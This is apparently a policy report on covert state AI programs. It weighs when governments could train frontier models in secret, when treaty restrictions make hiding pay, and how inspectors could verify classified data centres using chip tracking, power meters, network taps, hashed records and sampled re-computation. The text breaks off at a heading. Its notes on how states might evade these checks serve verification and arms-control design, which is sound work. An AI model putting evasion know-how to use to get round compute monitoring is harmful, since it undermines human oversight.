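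Training the larger model would take El Capitan eleven months, during which the nuclear stockpile work would have to stop or move elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so companies would probably have started much larger runs before El Capitan finished.

### Money

The four largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) spent $413 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026, according to Quartz. The US government's entire research budget is roughly $200 billion a year. At the lower forecast, the companies would spend as much as the whole federal commitment to Genesis about every three days, though not all of their spending is on AI.

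Money explains why governments have fallen behind, but a rich government could still afford the hardware for a frontier machine if it wanted one. The hardware in Colossus cost about half as much as the US Navy's newest aircraft carrier. American intelligence agencies spend about $100 billion a year and keep most of the details secret, so even the cost of a Colossus might fit into a classified budget over several years. The purchase would also be small relative to the chip market, since 100,000 Blackwells come to about 1 per cent of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

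### What hardware cannot supply

Before the final training run, researchers do many smaller ones to test designs, mixtures of data and ways to keep training stable. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company machines have consistently been about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, not counting these experiments. If the experiments took twice as much compute as the final run, 100,000 Blackwell chips would need about 193 days for the whole project, and El Capitan would need 2.7 years.

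Governments would also need people who can judge which experiments are worth running. Few people can, and companies can pay the best of them millions of dollars a year, while most American civil servants cannot earn much more than $200,000. The national laboratories have more freedom to set pay because contractors run them. They are also gaining experience through Genesis. According to ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, staff at Argonne's computing facility are helping a consortium called ModCon develop AI models and evaluation tools for science. This is useful practice, but building a scientific model, such as one for materials research, is very different from building a general-purpose frontier model.

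Secrecy makes hiring harder. Many leading AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and those without American citizenship can't normally get a security clearance. Clearances are also slow. Anthropic waited 18 months for one covering its facilities. The size of the largest AI data centre has recently doubled every seven months, and at that rate it would grow about sixfold in 18 months.

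Data may be the government's smallest problem. The government can gather public text as companies do, and it has intercepted messages and weapons research that no company can get. But it lacks the companies' records of how millions of people use a model and where the model fails, which help developers improve the next one.

The gap in training methods could matter much more. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, a laboratory using two-year-old methods would need about nine times as much compute as a company to get the same result, and El Capitan would need eight years instead of eleven months. Staff in a secret laboratory need not fall that far behind, because they can read published research and analyze models that anyone can download. But companies no longer publish many of their best methods.

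One government institute has come close to the frontier. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was among the strongest downloadable models at the time. The institute had hired researchers internationally and trained the model on Amazon's computers. This is fairly good evidence that a state can recruit the staff, but weaker evidence that it can do so in secret, because these researchers joined an open project whose results they could publish.

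### How a state could get what it lacks

A government that could not build these things might take or buy them, and the routes differ in what they would deliver.

The easiest way for a government to get frontier AI is to contract with a company. Ministries can already rent computers and buy models, and according to Argonne's announcement, Oracle would give the Energy Department immediate access to its AI computing. A government could use the same kind of contract to pay a company to train a model for one secret customer, which would give the state the company's chips, staff and methods together, as long as the company is willing.

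If the company refuses, the government may be able to compel it. The Defense Production Act lets the US government require companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the act also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. A president might use it to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, without taking over any company. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Hegseth threatened to use compulsion against Anthropic in February 2026 but did not follow through. Compulsion is also less effective for securing researchers than chips, because researchers can resign.

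A joint project would bring several companies' staff and machines under government direction. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise, but she sets out safety measures for it, including a board with the legal power to block new training runs and a team to develop ways of verifying international agreements. The original Manhattan Project also relied on companies. DuPont built and ran its plutonium plant, and other companies ran its uranium plants.

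The Genesis Mission is a much looser partnership, in which the government does not direct the companies' own frontier research. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, partners have contributed computing and technology worth $2.5 billion to its 297 projects, and teams usually own their inventions while the government gets the right to use them.

Nationalisation would go furthest, because the state would own the company. The US government has a wartime precedent in the railways, which it took over in 1917 and ran until 1920. But in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. An AI company could also lose its best people within weeks of a takeover, whereas a steel mill keeps most of its value when its owners change.

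A state that has fallen behind could steal a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined states without government help. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter would fill only about two terabytes. The state would gain a frontier model without a training run that an agency could detect. But the model would be out of date within a year or two, and the state would not learn from its parameters how to build the next one.

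### China

The line between state and company is less clear in China. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and no independent court is likely to protect a company that refuses. The state owns some large developers. One of them, the phone company China Telecom, said in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. But private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba made the best-known Chinese models, so the government also depends on engineers it does not employ.

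China has less computing power to draw on. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it had about 15 per cent of global AI supercomputer performance in March 2025, against 75 per cent for the United States. The Chinese machines in their data had a combined peak of 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If the government could have combined them all, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 76 days. The data are incomplete, and China's real total was several times larger. But machines in different cities cannot easily train one model, and using them all would have stopped the companies' own work.

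China also has the world's top-ranked supercomputer, LineShine, at a national centre in Shenzhen. The ranking is a poor guide to how fast it can train AI, because the test uses 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training uses 16-bit or 8-bit. At the speed LineShine reached in the test, the training run would take about seven years. LineShine could be much faster if its chips have special circuits for AI.

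The Chinese government can probably commandeer what it needs more easily than the American government can, but doing so would harm its companies more. This power also creates a problem for any charter that exempts AI under state authority, as the plan by Trager and colleagues does, because Beijing could plausibly claim that most large Chinese laboratories are under its authority, or that almost none are.

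### Which secret programs are plausible now

The United States government could probably train a large model on its own, but not one that matches the best commercial models of 2026. Its El Capitan supercomputer could handle a training run about as large as the biggest known ones of 2023 and 2024, and with current methods the resulting model would be more capable than the models of that time. It may be capable enough for a dangerous specialty such as attacking power grids. A frontier program would need a much larger secret machine. The chip market is big enough that one could exist, but the government would also need several hundred skilled people, and it has shown no sign of recruiting them.

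Having company engineers work on a government machine would solve the staffing problem. This looks more plausible from 2027 or 2028, when the larger machines should arrive, than it does today.

The most plausible secret frontier program now is one that a company runs under classification. The company would set aside part of its own data centre, assign staff with security clearances and train the model for the government alone. New Carlisle has far more computing power than the 100,000 chips in the estimate above, so a company could do this without stopping its commercial work. Such a program would use buildings and chips already on an agency's civilian list.

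Several developments would make a program without the companies more likely:

- The government gains sole control of a cluster of 100,000 or more modern chips. The chip counts of Mission and Vision will be informative, as will the division of computing time at Argonne.
- Congress votes tens of billions of dollars for AI machines, and the Energy Department stops looking for private investors.
- The government raises pay limits for AI researchers or clears large numbers of them quickly, and well-known researchers leave companies for national laboratories or stop publishing.
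- A president uses the Defense Production Act to claim computing power rather than finished models.
- Training methods improve so much that existing machines are enough. At a threefold gain each year, El Capitan's 329 days would shrink to about 37 within two years, provided that the laboratory had the new methods.

The clearest sign that a government could build frontier AI without the companies would be a national laboratory openly releasing a general-purpose model as good as the companies' best. Such a release would show that the laboratory had the staff and methods as well as the chips. But a laboratory capable of this might have good reasons to keep its model secret.

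## Would restrictions push frontier AI into classified programs?

If an agency limited what AI companies could do in the open, governments might move frontier AI work from those companies into classified programs. This migration would leave inspectors watching the safer part of the industry while the riskiest training went on in secret.

### Four routes into secrecy

The easiest route into a classified program is to relabel a commercial project as defence work. A company signs a contract with a ministry and keeps the same staff and chips. Companies would be tempted to do so if civilian limits were strict and the charter exempted work based on its purpose or contract. They would lose public sales of the model, at least for a while, and some of their engineers would need clearances. The agency would see a block of chips leave the civilian list, and a large payment might appear in the defence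 budget.

Relabelling becomes easier as commercial computing moves into classified buildings. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, will run its cloud in high-security data centres for American intelligence and defence customers.

A government could also move a company's staff and chips into its own program. It would have the most reason to do so if the rules applied to companies but not to ministries. This takes longer and costs more than relabelling, because the government has to find a site, get the staff security clearances and match their pay. Outsiders might notice if well-known researchers changed jobs and stopped publishing.

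Placing a whole company under classification would be more drastic. Officials might do it because they saw the company's models as weapons, whether or not a treaty existed. The company would lose its customers and probably its foreign staff, and it might sue. This route is the hardest to hide because the public notices when a popular product disappears, as it did when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

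Finally, a government could sign a treaty and then start a new secret program, perhaps because it expected a decisive advantage or suspected that its rival was already cheating. It would have to duplicate much of what companies already have, and the program would leave traces in chip sales, suppliers' records and electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 megawatts.

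Chip records limit how large such a program could be, but not by much. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents produced to the companies that own them. With more work they could probably trace all but about a million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million unaccounted for. At the practical speed used earlier, 300,000 H100s in one place could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks. But the missing chips presumably have many owners, and a government would have to gather them without anyone noticing.

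### When hiding pays

The incentive to hide work can be written as an inequality. A government gains from secrecy when:

G > C + p × L

G is the expected gain from doing the work secretly instead of obeying the rules. C is the cost of secrecy, p is the probability that others detect the program, and L is the penalty if they do.

Take some purely illustrative numbers. Suppose a secret program would bring a gain of 20 units, secrecy costs 8, the chance of detection is 40 per cent and the penalty is 50:

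8 + 0.4 × 50 = 28

The gain is 20, which is smaller than 28, so the government obeys. Now suppose the charter exempts military AI. Other countries may still discover the program, but the government has broken no rule and faces no penalty. The right-hand side falls to 8, and the gain from the secret program exceeds it by 12 units. Better detection would not deter the government, because even certain discovery carries no penalty.

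In practice the penalty might not fall quite to zero, because a rival that discovered the program could rush to match it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that fear of such a rush could make two governments willing to warn each other about large training runs.

A ban can increase the gain from cheating as well as the penalty. When everyone is racing, a secret program may produce only a short lead. If rivals have stopped, the same program could produce a much longer one. Raise the gain in the example from 20 to 35, and the government cheats despite the penalty. To deter it again, the agency would need a chance of detection above:

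(35 − 8) ÷ 50 = 54 per cent

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 under a deal that each can verify. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in this scenario would have a less than 10 per cent chance of staying undetected and progressing fast enough, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. But with the illustrative costs above, a 10 per cent chance would still justify cheating for any prize worth more than 280 units. *Additional research for Plan A*, also from the AI Futures Project, acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about its modelling of covert projects.

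A reader of the project's blog objected that China would benefit no matter what happened from signing and then cheating, because the deal would slow America down. That is a good reason to sign in bad faith but a weaker reason to cheat afterwards, because China would also get the American slowdown by complying, and could lose it if anyone discovered a secret program.

An agency has the least control over the penalty, because other governments decide how to respond to a breach. Brundage notes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling".

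### The Soviet biological weapons program

A state that cheated on the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had little to fear. The convention banned the development and production of biological weapons but, as The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* points out, had no formal system for monitoring compliance. When the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, the country was beginning a massive expansion of a biological weapons program that dated from the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975.

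Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. FAS estimates that the whole program employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people at its peak, in 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories. Some other estimates are about twice as high. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former second-in-command, described more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. His *Biohazard* also lists the ministries of defence, agriculture and health among the participants.

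In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American analysts were sceptical but could not demand an inspection. The breakthrough came in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain confronted Moscow the following May, but Soviet officials denied everything. Ken Alibek, another Biopreparat scientist, defected to the United States in 1992. The program's full extent emerged only after both men had defected (Chas 2022).

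The program therefore ran for 17 years under the convention before a senior insider exposed it, which is discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. With 25,000 staff, that is one such defection per 425,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a secret AI program with 500 staff could expect one about every 850 years. The comparison is crude, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel and faced terrible punishment. American secrets leak much more often.

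The Soviet biological weapons program is strong evidence that a state will break a treaty when it sees military value in doing so and expects no inspections. It is weaker evidence that restrictions push work into secret programs. The program was secret long before the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and Soviet leaders expanded it partly because new genetic methods promised better weapons. The convention gave them a stronger reason to use a civilian cover, but they probably would have wanted the weapons anyway.

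A secret AI program would also be easier to find than a Soviet weapons laboratory, which could pass for a vaccine plant. A frontier training cluster is hard to disguise as anything other than a data centre.

### Nuclear tests after 1963

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy.

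By early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from seismology. Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

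In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections but accepted a ban that did not cover underground tests, a fallback Western governments had long favoured (ADST, 2016). Negotiators then reached agreement in only 12 days. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country conducting the test.

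The usual counts of nuclear tests show how the two largest powers responded:

| | Tests to the end of 1963 | Underground tests among these | Tests from 1964, all underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | About 130 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 2 | 494 |

Both countries tested more often after the treaty. The United States averaged about 18 tests a year before it and 24 a year afterward, until its last test in 1992. The Soviet Union averaged about 15 a year before it and 18 a year afterward, up to 1990. The earlier averages are lower partly because both sides stopped testing for almost three years from late 1958.

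The Soviet Union moved its tests underground almost entirely in response to the treaty. The United States had already started doing so, so the treaty explains less of the American shift. Neither country had to violate the treaty to keep testing, because underground tests remained legal.

The test ban is the better precedent for a military exemption in an AI treaty. It reduced radioactive fallout, one of its main aims, but did not stop either side from developing new warheads. Similarly, an AI agency with a military exemption might make commercial models safer while armed forces trained more powerful ones in secret.

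### The price of secrecy

Secrecy hinders research because scientists in a classified laboratory cannot easily ask outsiders for help or let them find mistakes. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario pointed out that Google researchers published the transformer design, on which OpenAI and Anthropic then built their success. A secret program would get no such help from outsiders with the methods it didn't publish.

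Recruitment would suffer too. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Count AIs* notes that the government has long struggled to recruit people early in their careers, and describes the US Tech Force, which plans to hire about 1,000 technologists a year for one- or two-year terms. Its fellows will work across the whole government on software, cybersecurity and project management as well as AI, and few of them are likely to know how to train a frontier model.

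A secret frontier model also has only one customer, so the government would have to pay most of the cost that a company normally recovers from the public. The hardware in xAI's Colossus cost about 35 times the maximum value of each of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with frontier developers.

According to Rodriguez and Cox, supporters of the *AI 2040* plan argue that these costs would prevent a covert project on smuggled chips from keeping pace with open ones. The plan would let open projects continue under supervision. If a treaty stopped open projects instead, a slow secret program could still overtake them.

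### Secrecy without a treaty

Governments may classify frontier AI even if no agency ever restricts it. The United States moved in that direction during 2026:

- In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system of government reviews before release. Officials would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models it covered, and developers would give them access for up to 30 days, as R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) explains.
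- By August the framework for these reviews was ready, but the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.
- Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a task force on AI. Emil Michael of the Pentagon is one of its three vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

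The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an international agency's inspectors would face a similar barrier.

Officials took these steps largely because models had become very good at hacking, and none of the steps responded to an international restriction. They concern how the government tests models and who may see the results. They are not evidence that any company has moved its frontier training into a classified program.

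### Telling the two causes apart

The right remedy depends on why AI work moves into classified programs. Looser rules might bring back work that moved because of restrictions, but they would do little about work that a government wanted to hide anyway for its military value.

The classified share of frontier work can be a misleading measure of how much work restrictions push into classified programs. Suppose that, before a treaty, companies and governments together carry out ten large training runs a year, two of them classified. Strict civilian rules then cut the total to six, three of them classified. The classified share rises from 20 to 50 per cent with only one more classified run, mainly because companies cut unclassified runs from eight to three.

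The timing of the company's defence contract would help explain that extra run. If the rules caused the run, the company probably signed shortly before or after they took effect, and the model may have had no obvious military purpose. If military value caused it, the contract more likely followed a demonstration of some dangerous skill. A similar change in a major power outside the treaty would also suggest that the rules were not the cause.

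### How the five positions change the incentive

| Position | Effect on the incentive | Work most likely to go secret |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt military AI | Removes most of the penalty | Any project that a ministry will sponsor |
| Cover every large training run | Keeps the penalty, but a ban also increases the gain from cheating | New programs that break the treaty |
| Separate institutions | Depends on whether the military body can impose a penalty | General-purpose models that neither body covers |
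| Certified national oversight | Makes obeying cheaper, because foreigners see no secrets | Programs that the national authority agrees to overlook |
| No inspection of major powers | Leaves no rule to escape, but the threat of sabotage rewards hiding | Projects that a rival might attack |

Companies' incentive to relabel civilian AI work as military depends on how much stricter the civilian rules are. A military exemption would cause little migration if civilian rules were light, because companies would have little to escape, but a strict civilian limit would give them a strong incentive to move. Trager and colleagues propose licences for large training runs, and the risk of migration under their plan would grow if states later turned the licensing threshold into a ban.

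A duty to declare every large run, military or civilian, would do most to discourage relabelling, because a company would gain nothing by calling its project military.

A system for certifying states' AI regulation needs a penalty that governments care about. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes barring states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI. That would be a serious threat to most countries, but a much weaker one to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China is building its own supply, which would weaken the threat there too.

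The sceptics' position sets no rules for the major powers, so rules would not push their projects into classified programs. But deterrence by sabotage gives each government a reason to hide its best project before a rival attacks it. Unlike a treaty penalty, the threat of sabotage applies even to legal projects.

### Signs that migration has begun

Some of the best evidence that frontier AI was moving into classified programs would be a growing gap between the number of chips a country bought and the number declared at its civilian data centres. Another sign would be that public models stopped improving while their developers' spending kept rising. A third would be growth in government payments to those developers from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion, which could pay for a frontier model.

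Each sign could have another explanation. In August 2026, for example, Congress began asking why the US government's AI testing centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. The findings might have become secret, but América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* also describes a small office that has lost staff, has no permanent leader and receives only $10 million a year. Several signs together would be more persuasive, especially if they appeared soon after a new rule took effect.

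Governments would also need a count of classified training runs from before the rules began. A state that reported three in a treaty's first year might have moved all three out of companies, or it might already have been carrying out three a year. Without the earlier count, neither supporters nor opponents of the treaty could tell which.

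## Can inspectors check a classified data centre without learning its secrets?

A government could publish how many classified training runs it carried out each year, but its rivals would believe the figure only if somebody had checked it. Inspectors would have to do this inside facilities built partly to keep foreigners out.

States could save a lot of money by limiting their weapons, but they rarely agree to do so. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, mainly blame the difficulty of monitoring. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same access may reveal its weaknesses to a rival. If no level of access satisfies both sides, they continue to arm.

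Inspectors can sometimes avoid learning secrets by checking only one narrow thing. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Uppsala University (2026). By watching the gate, each side learned about the banned missiles but much less about how the factory worked.

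AI is harder to monitor this way. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Using this comparison, Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, analyse intelligence and train a military model. An inspector who checked a training run might also learn how quickly a state can gather computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

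Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make AI rules credible without exposing secrets. Daley thinks better tools also create a new danger, because software that can find a forbidden run in monitoring data can also find other things. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with satellite images and hiring records, these reports might reveal when the next model is due. A government that fears this will hand over less data. Its rival will then be less certain and ask for more access, which will make the first government more fearful. Daley has not measured how much such records reveal, so this mechanism is plausible but not established.

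### One inspection, step by step

Suppose a treaty limits every training run to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a defence ministry declares a secret site with 20,000 chips. Inspectors want to know whether anyone there broke the limit in the past 90 days.

Inspectors start by counting the chips. At their theoretical top speed, 20,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or sixteen times the limit. The count shows that the site could have broken the rule, but not whether it did. To allow the count, the ministry has to reveal the site's location and size. Counting needs no new technology and could begin at once, according to MIRI's survey of methods, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Cameras could then show that the chips stay where they are. Staff could cover unrelated equipment, as managed access allows under the chemical weapons treaty. The MIRI draft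 treaty would also let sensitive sites limit physical access.

What the chips have been doing is a much harder question. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify six largely independent ways to check large AI projects, which they call layers:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network
- sensors that measure power and other physical signs
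- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They argue that any one layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so the system could still work if one layer failed. But they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people are available sooner, though nobody knows how reliable they would be.

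Power meters are the simplest sensors. If the 20,000 chips worked constantly at the practical speed used earlier, they would perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A 5 per cent error in that estimate would leave about 3 × 10²⁴ operations unaccounted for. That is below this treaty's limit but three times the limit in the MIRI draft, so meters suit high limits better than low ones. They also show when the site is busy and how often it breaks down, which could help an enemy. The meters are ordinary equipment, but engineers still lack a dependable way to turn their readings into a count of operations.

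According to the MIRI survey, power readings alone probably could not distinguish training from other work if a government were trying to hide it. In an early demonstration, Hausenloy and Li gave readings of power, memory use and temperature to an AI inspector based on Claude, which used them to judge whether a system was training or running a model. Cankaya cites this work in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, but still thinks that inspectors would need evidence about individual computations.

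Cankaya would put taps on the cables that connect groups of chips to the rest of the site, much as inspectors stood at the gate in Votkinsk. Each tap would copy the traffic and turn it into hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data. The ministry would keep the data, and the inspectors would receive only the hashes, from which they could not practically recover it. If the ministry later changed its records, they would no longer match the hashes.

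These records can prove that the data have not changed since they passed through the tap, but not that the work was legal. The hashes reveal almost nothing about the data's content, though their timing could reveal activity at the data centre. To prevent this, Cankaya proposes that the ministry's own equipment resend the hashes in batches or at random times, while the inspectors' equipment checks that none have been changed. Stock exchanges and defence networks already use taps, but he knows of no commercial product that does the hashing he needs. Training is also harder to monitor than inference, because the chips exchange far more data with each other.

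Chips could instead keep signed records of their own work. These records would give inspectors the most detailed view, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. Researchers and companies found 55 weaknesses in the relevant security features of Intel and AMD products in 2024. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Repeating a sample of the work

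Inspectors can check whether the records are true by choosing some at random and having the work done again. In Cankaya's design, this happens inside the ministry's data centre on three small, isolated groups of computers. The ministry trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the last. Each group repeats the work on the same data, and no answer leaves unless all three answers match.

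The chance of catching hidden work depends on its share of the records and the number of samples:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − hidden share)^samples

The table applies this to the 20,000-chip site. It assumes that the taps captured the hidden work and that a repeat always exposes a false record.

| Hidden work | Share of the site's work | 300 samples | 3,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run at this treaty's limit, 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 per cent | Almost certain | Almost certain |
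| A run at the MIRI draft's limit, 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 per cent | 99 per cent | Almost certain |
| The adaptation to intercepted messages, 6 × 10²² FLOP | 0.1 per cent | 25 per cent | 94 per cent |

A modest sample is therefore enough to find a large violation, and the inspectors could leave most of the ministry's work unchecked. But the checks would also pick up innocent errors. If a technical fault spoiled one repeat in a thousand, 3,000 samples would produce about three false alarms. Cankaya wants both sides to test for such faults in advance and agree how to investigate them. Each investigation would require the ministry to disclose more, which it hoped to avoid.

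Even an honest repeat of a computation may give a slightly different answer, because AI chips round numbers and the rounding depends on how they divided the work. In 2026 Cankaya demonstrated software that reproduces the rounding exactly for Qwen3 4B, a model with about four billion parameters. The trillion-parameter model is about 250 times larger, and he has not yet made the software efficient.

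This step also carries the greatest risk of a leak. The inspectors' computer has to process the model and its secret data, and leaking even a few bits could matter. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing the data to the checker, may eventually remove that risk. Researchers needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 fragments of text once. That is far too slow for checking everything, but it might be fast enough for a small sample.

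Inspectors could use a much simpler check at a site that only runs finished models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limiting the connections between groups of perhaps 128 chips, so that the groups could still run models but could not efficiently train a large one together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. According to the survey, this would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. It also estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of secure device for monitoring existing chips in under two years, while most other methods need years of research. Limiting connections looks like the best place to start for military sites, but it cannot help where the ministry has permission to train models.

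### A yes or no and nothing else

At the end of the inspection, the foreign government would learn only whether any run had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty has to fix that limit. If inspectors could choose a new one each time, they could narrow down the size of a secret run by testing one limit after another. Ten answers would shrink the range of possible sizes by a factor of about a thousand.

Inspectors also need the answer in time. The 20,000 chips could reach the limit in two weeks, so inspectors who check every 90 days might find the violation more than two months after the ministry copied the model elsewhere. Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue during training.

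Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades. Their solution is an information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and shows only whether the result meets an agreed test. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to develop such devices for plutonium from dismantled weapons. The plutonium's weight, shape and exact composition could help someone understand the weapon's design, so the two governments would not let inspectors see the measurements themselves.

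Engineers designed a system that measured radiation from a closed container. A shielded computer checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount, and lights showed yes or no. American scientists demonstrated a related system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, using a real weapon component without revealing the classified readings. Russian engineers later built a version and showed it to Americans in 2009, using unclassified plutonium.

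The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002, and the IAEA never used the equipment developed under it to verify weapon material. The measurement worked, but the governments had not settled how much plutonium to submit, how long inspections would last or who would pay. The new American and Russian leaders were also less interested. A technical problem remained as well, because the country that owned the plutonium had to trust that the device leaked no secrets, and the inspectors had to trust that nobody had rigged it.

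Britain and Norway began working on that problem in 2007. The NPT forbids Britain to help other states make nuclear weapons, so the two countries used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-weapon state and British inspectors followed a mock weapon as its owners took it apart. The information barrier, which the two countries had designed together, showed a green or red light without revealing the measurement. An exercise in Britain the following year tested managed access at a sensitive site. The work is encouraging evidence that a state with nuclear weapons and one without can build an information barrier together, although these two were allies and nothing about the cobalt was secret.

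A similar device for AI would be much more complicated. A plutonium detector makes a few comparisons, whereas repeating a sample of AI work takes trillions of operations on chips that both rivals may distrust. According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. His design avoids the need for mutually trusted chips by having each side's computers check the other's, but engineers have yet to build the whole system and test it against attacks.

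### Sites that nobody has declared

Even a perfect inspection of the declared site would not rule out a second one that the ministry had kept secret. Satellites can find large buildings and sometimes their heat, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing. Electricity records are also inconclusive, because a site with 10,000 chips would draw about 15 megawatts at the rate used earlier, and many factories use as much.

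The MIRI survey favours tracking the chips themselves. Few factories can make them. Smaller data centres can increasingly work together on one training run, so inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips, from the factory until the chips are destroyed. This would be easier for new chips than for those already sold.

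Governments would also use spies. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and an AI agency probably would too. But most of its information about American sites would come from China, and most of its information about Chinese sites from the United States, so the agency would have to check accusations from a rival with an obvious motive to make them.

Whistleblowers are more likely when a programme has a large staff. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI named as contributors to GPT-4 and more than 1,200 whom Google named for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance of at least one report, compared with 26 per cent for 30 people. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that it may be far too high for loyal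 staff under a harsh government. AI may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty came with the most specific estimates yet published of what intelligence agencies could find. The table gives these estimates and adds how long each site would take to complete training runs of two sizes, at the practical speed used earlier.

| Chips at the secret site | Would agencies find it? | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
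|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 days | 145 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 29 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 289 days | 40 years |
| 100 | Hard to find | 8 years | 400 years |

These judgements come from researchers who favour a treaty, and nobody has tested them. If they are roughly right, agencies would probably notice a single site large enough to train a model like Grok 4 within a year, but would have much more trouble enforcing a low limit.

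### A joint trial

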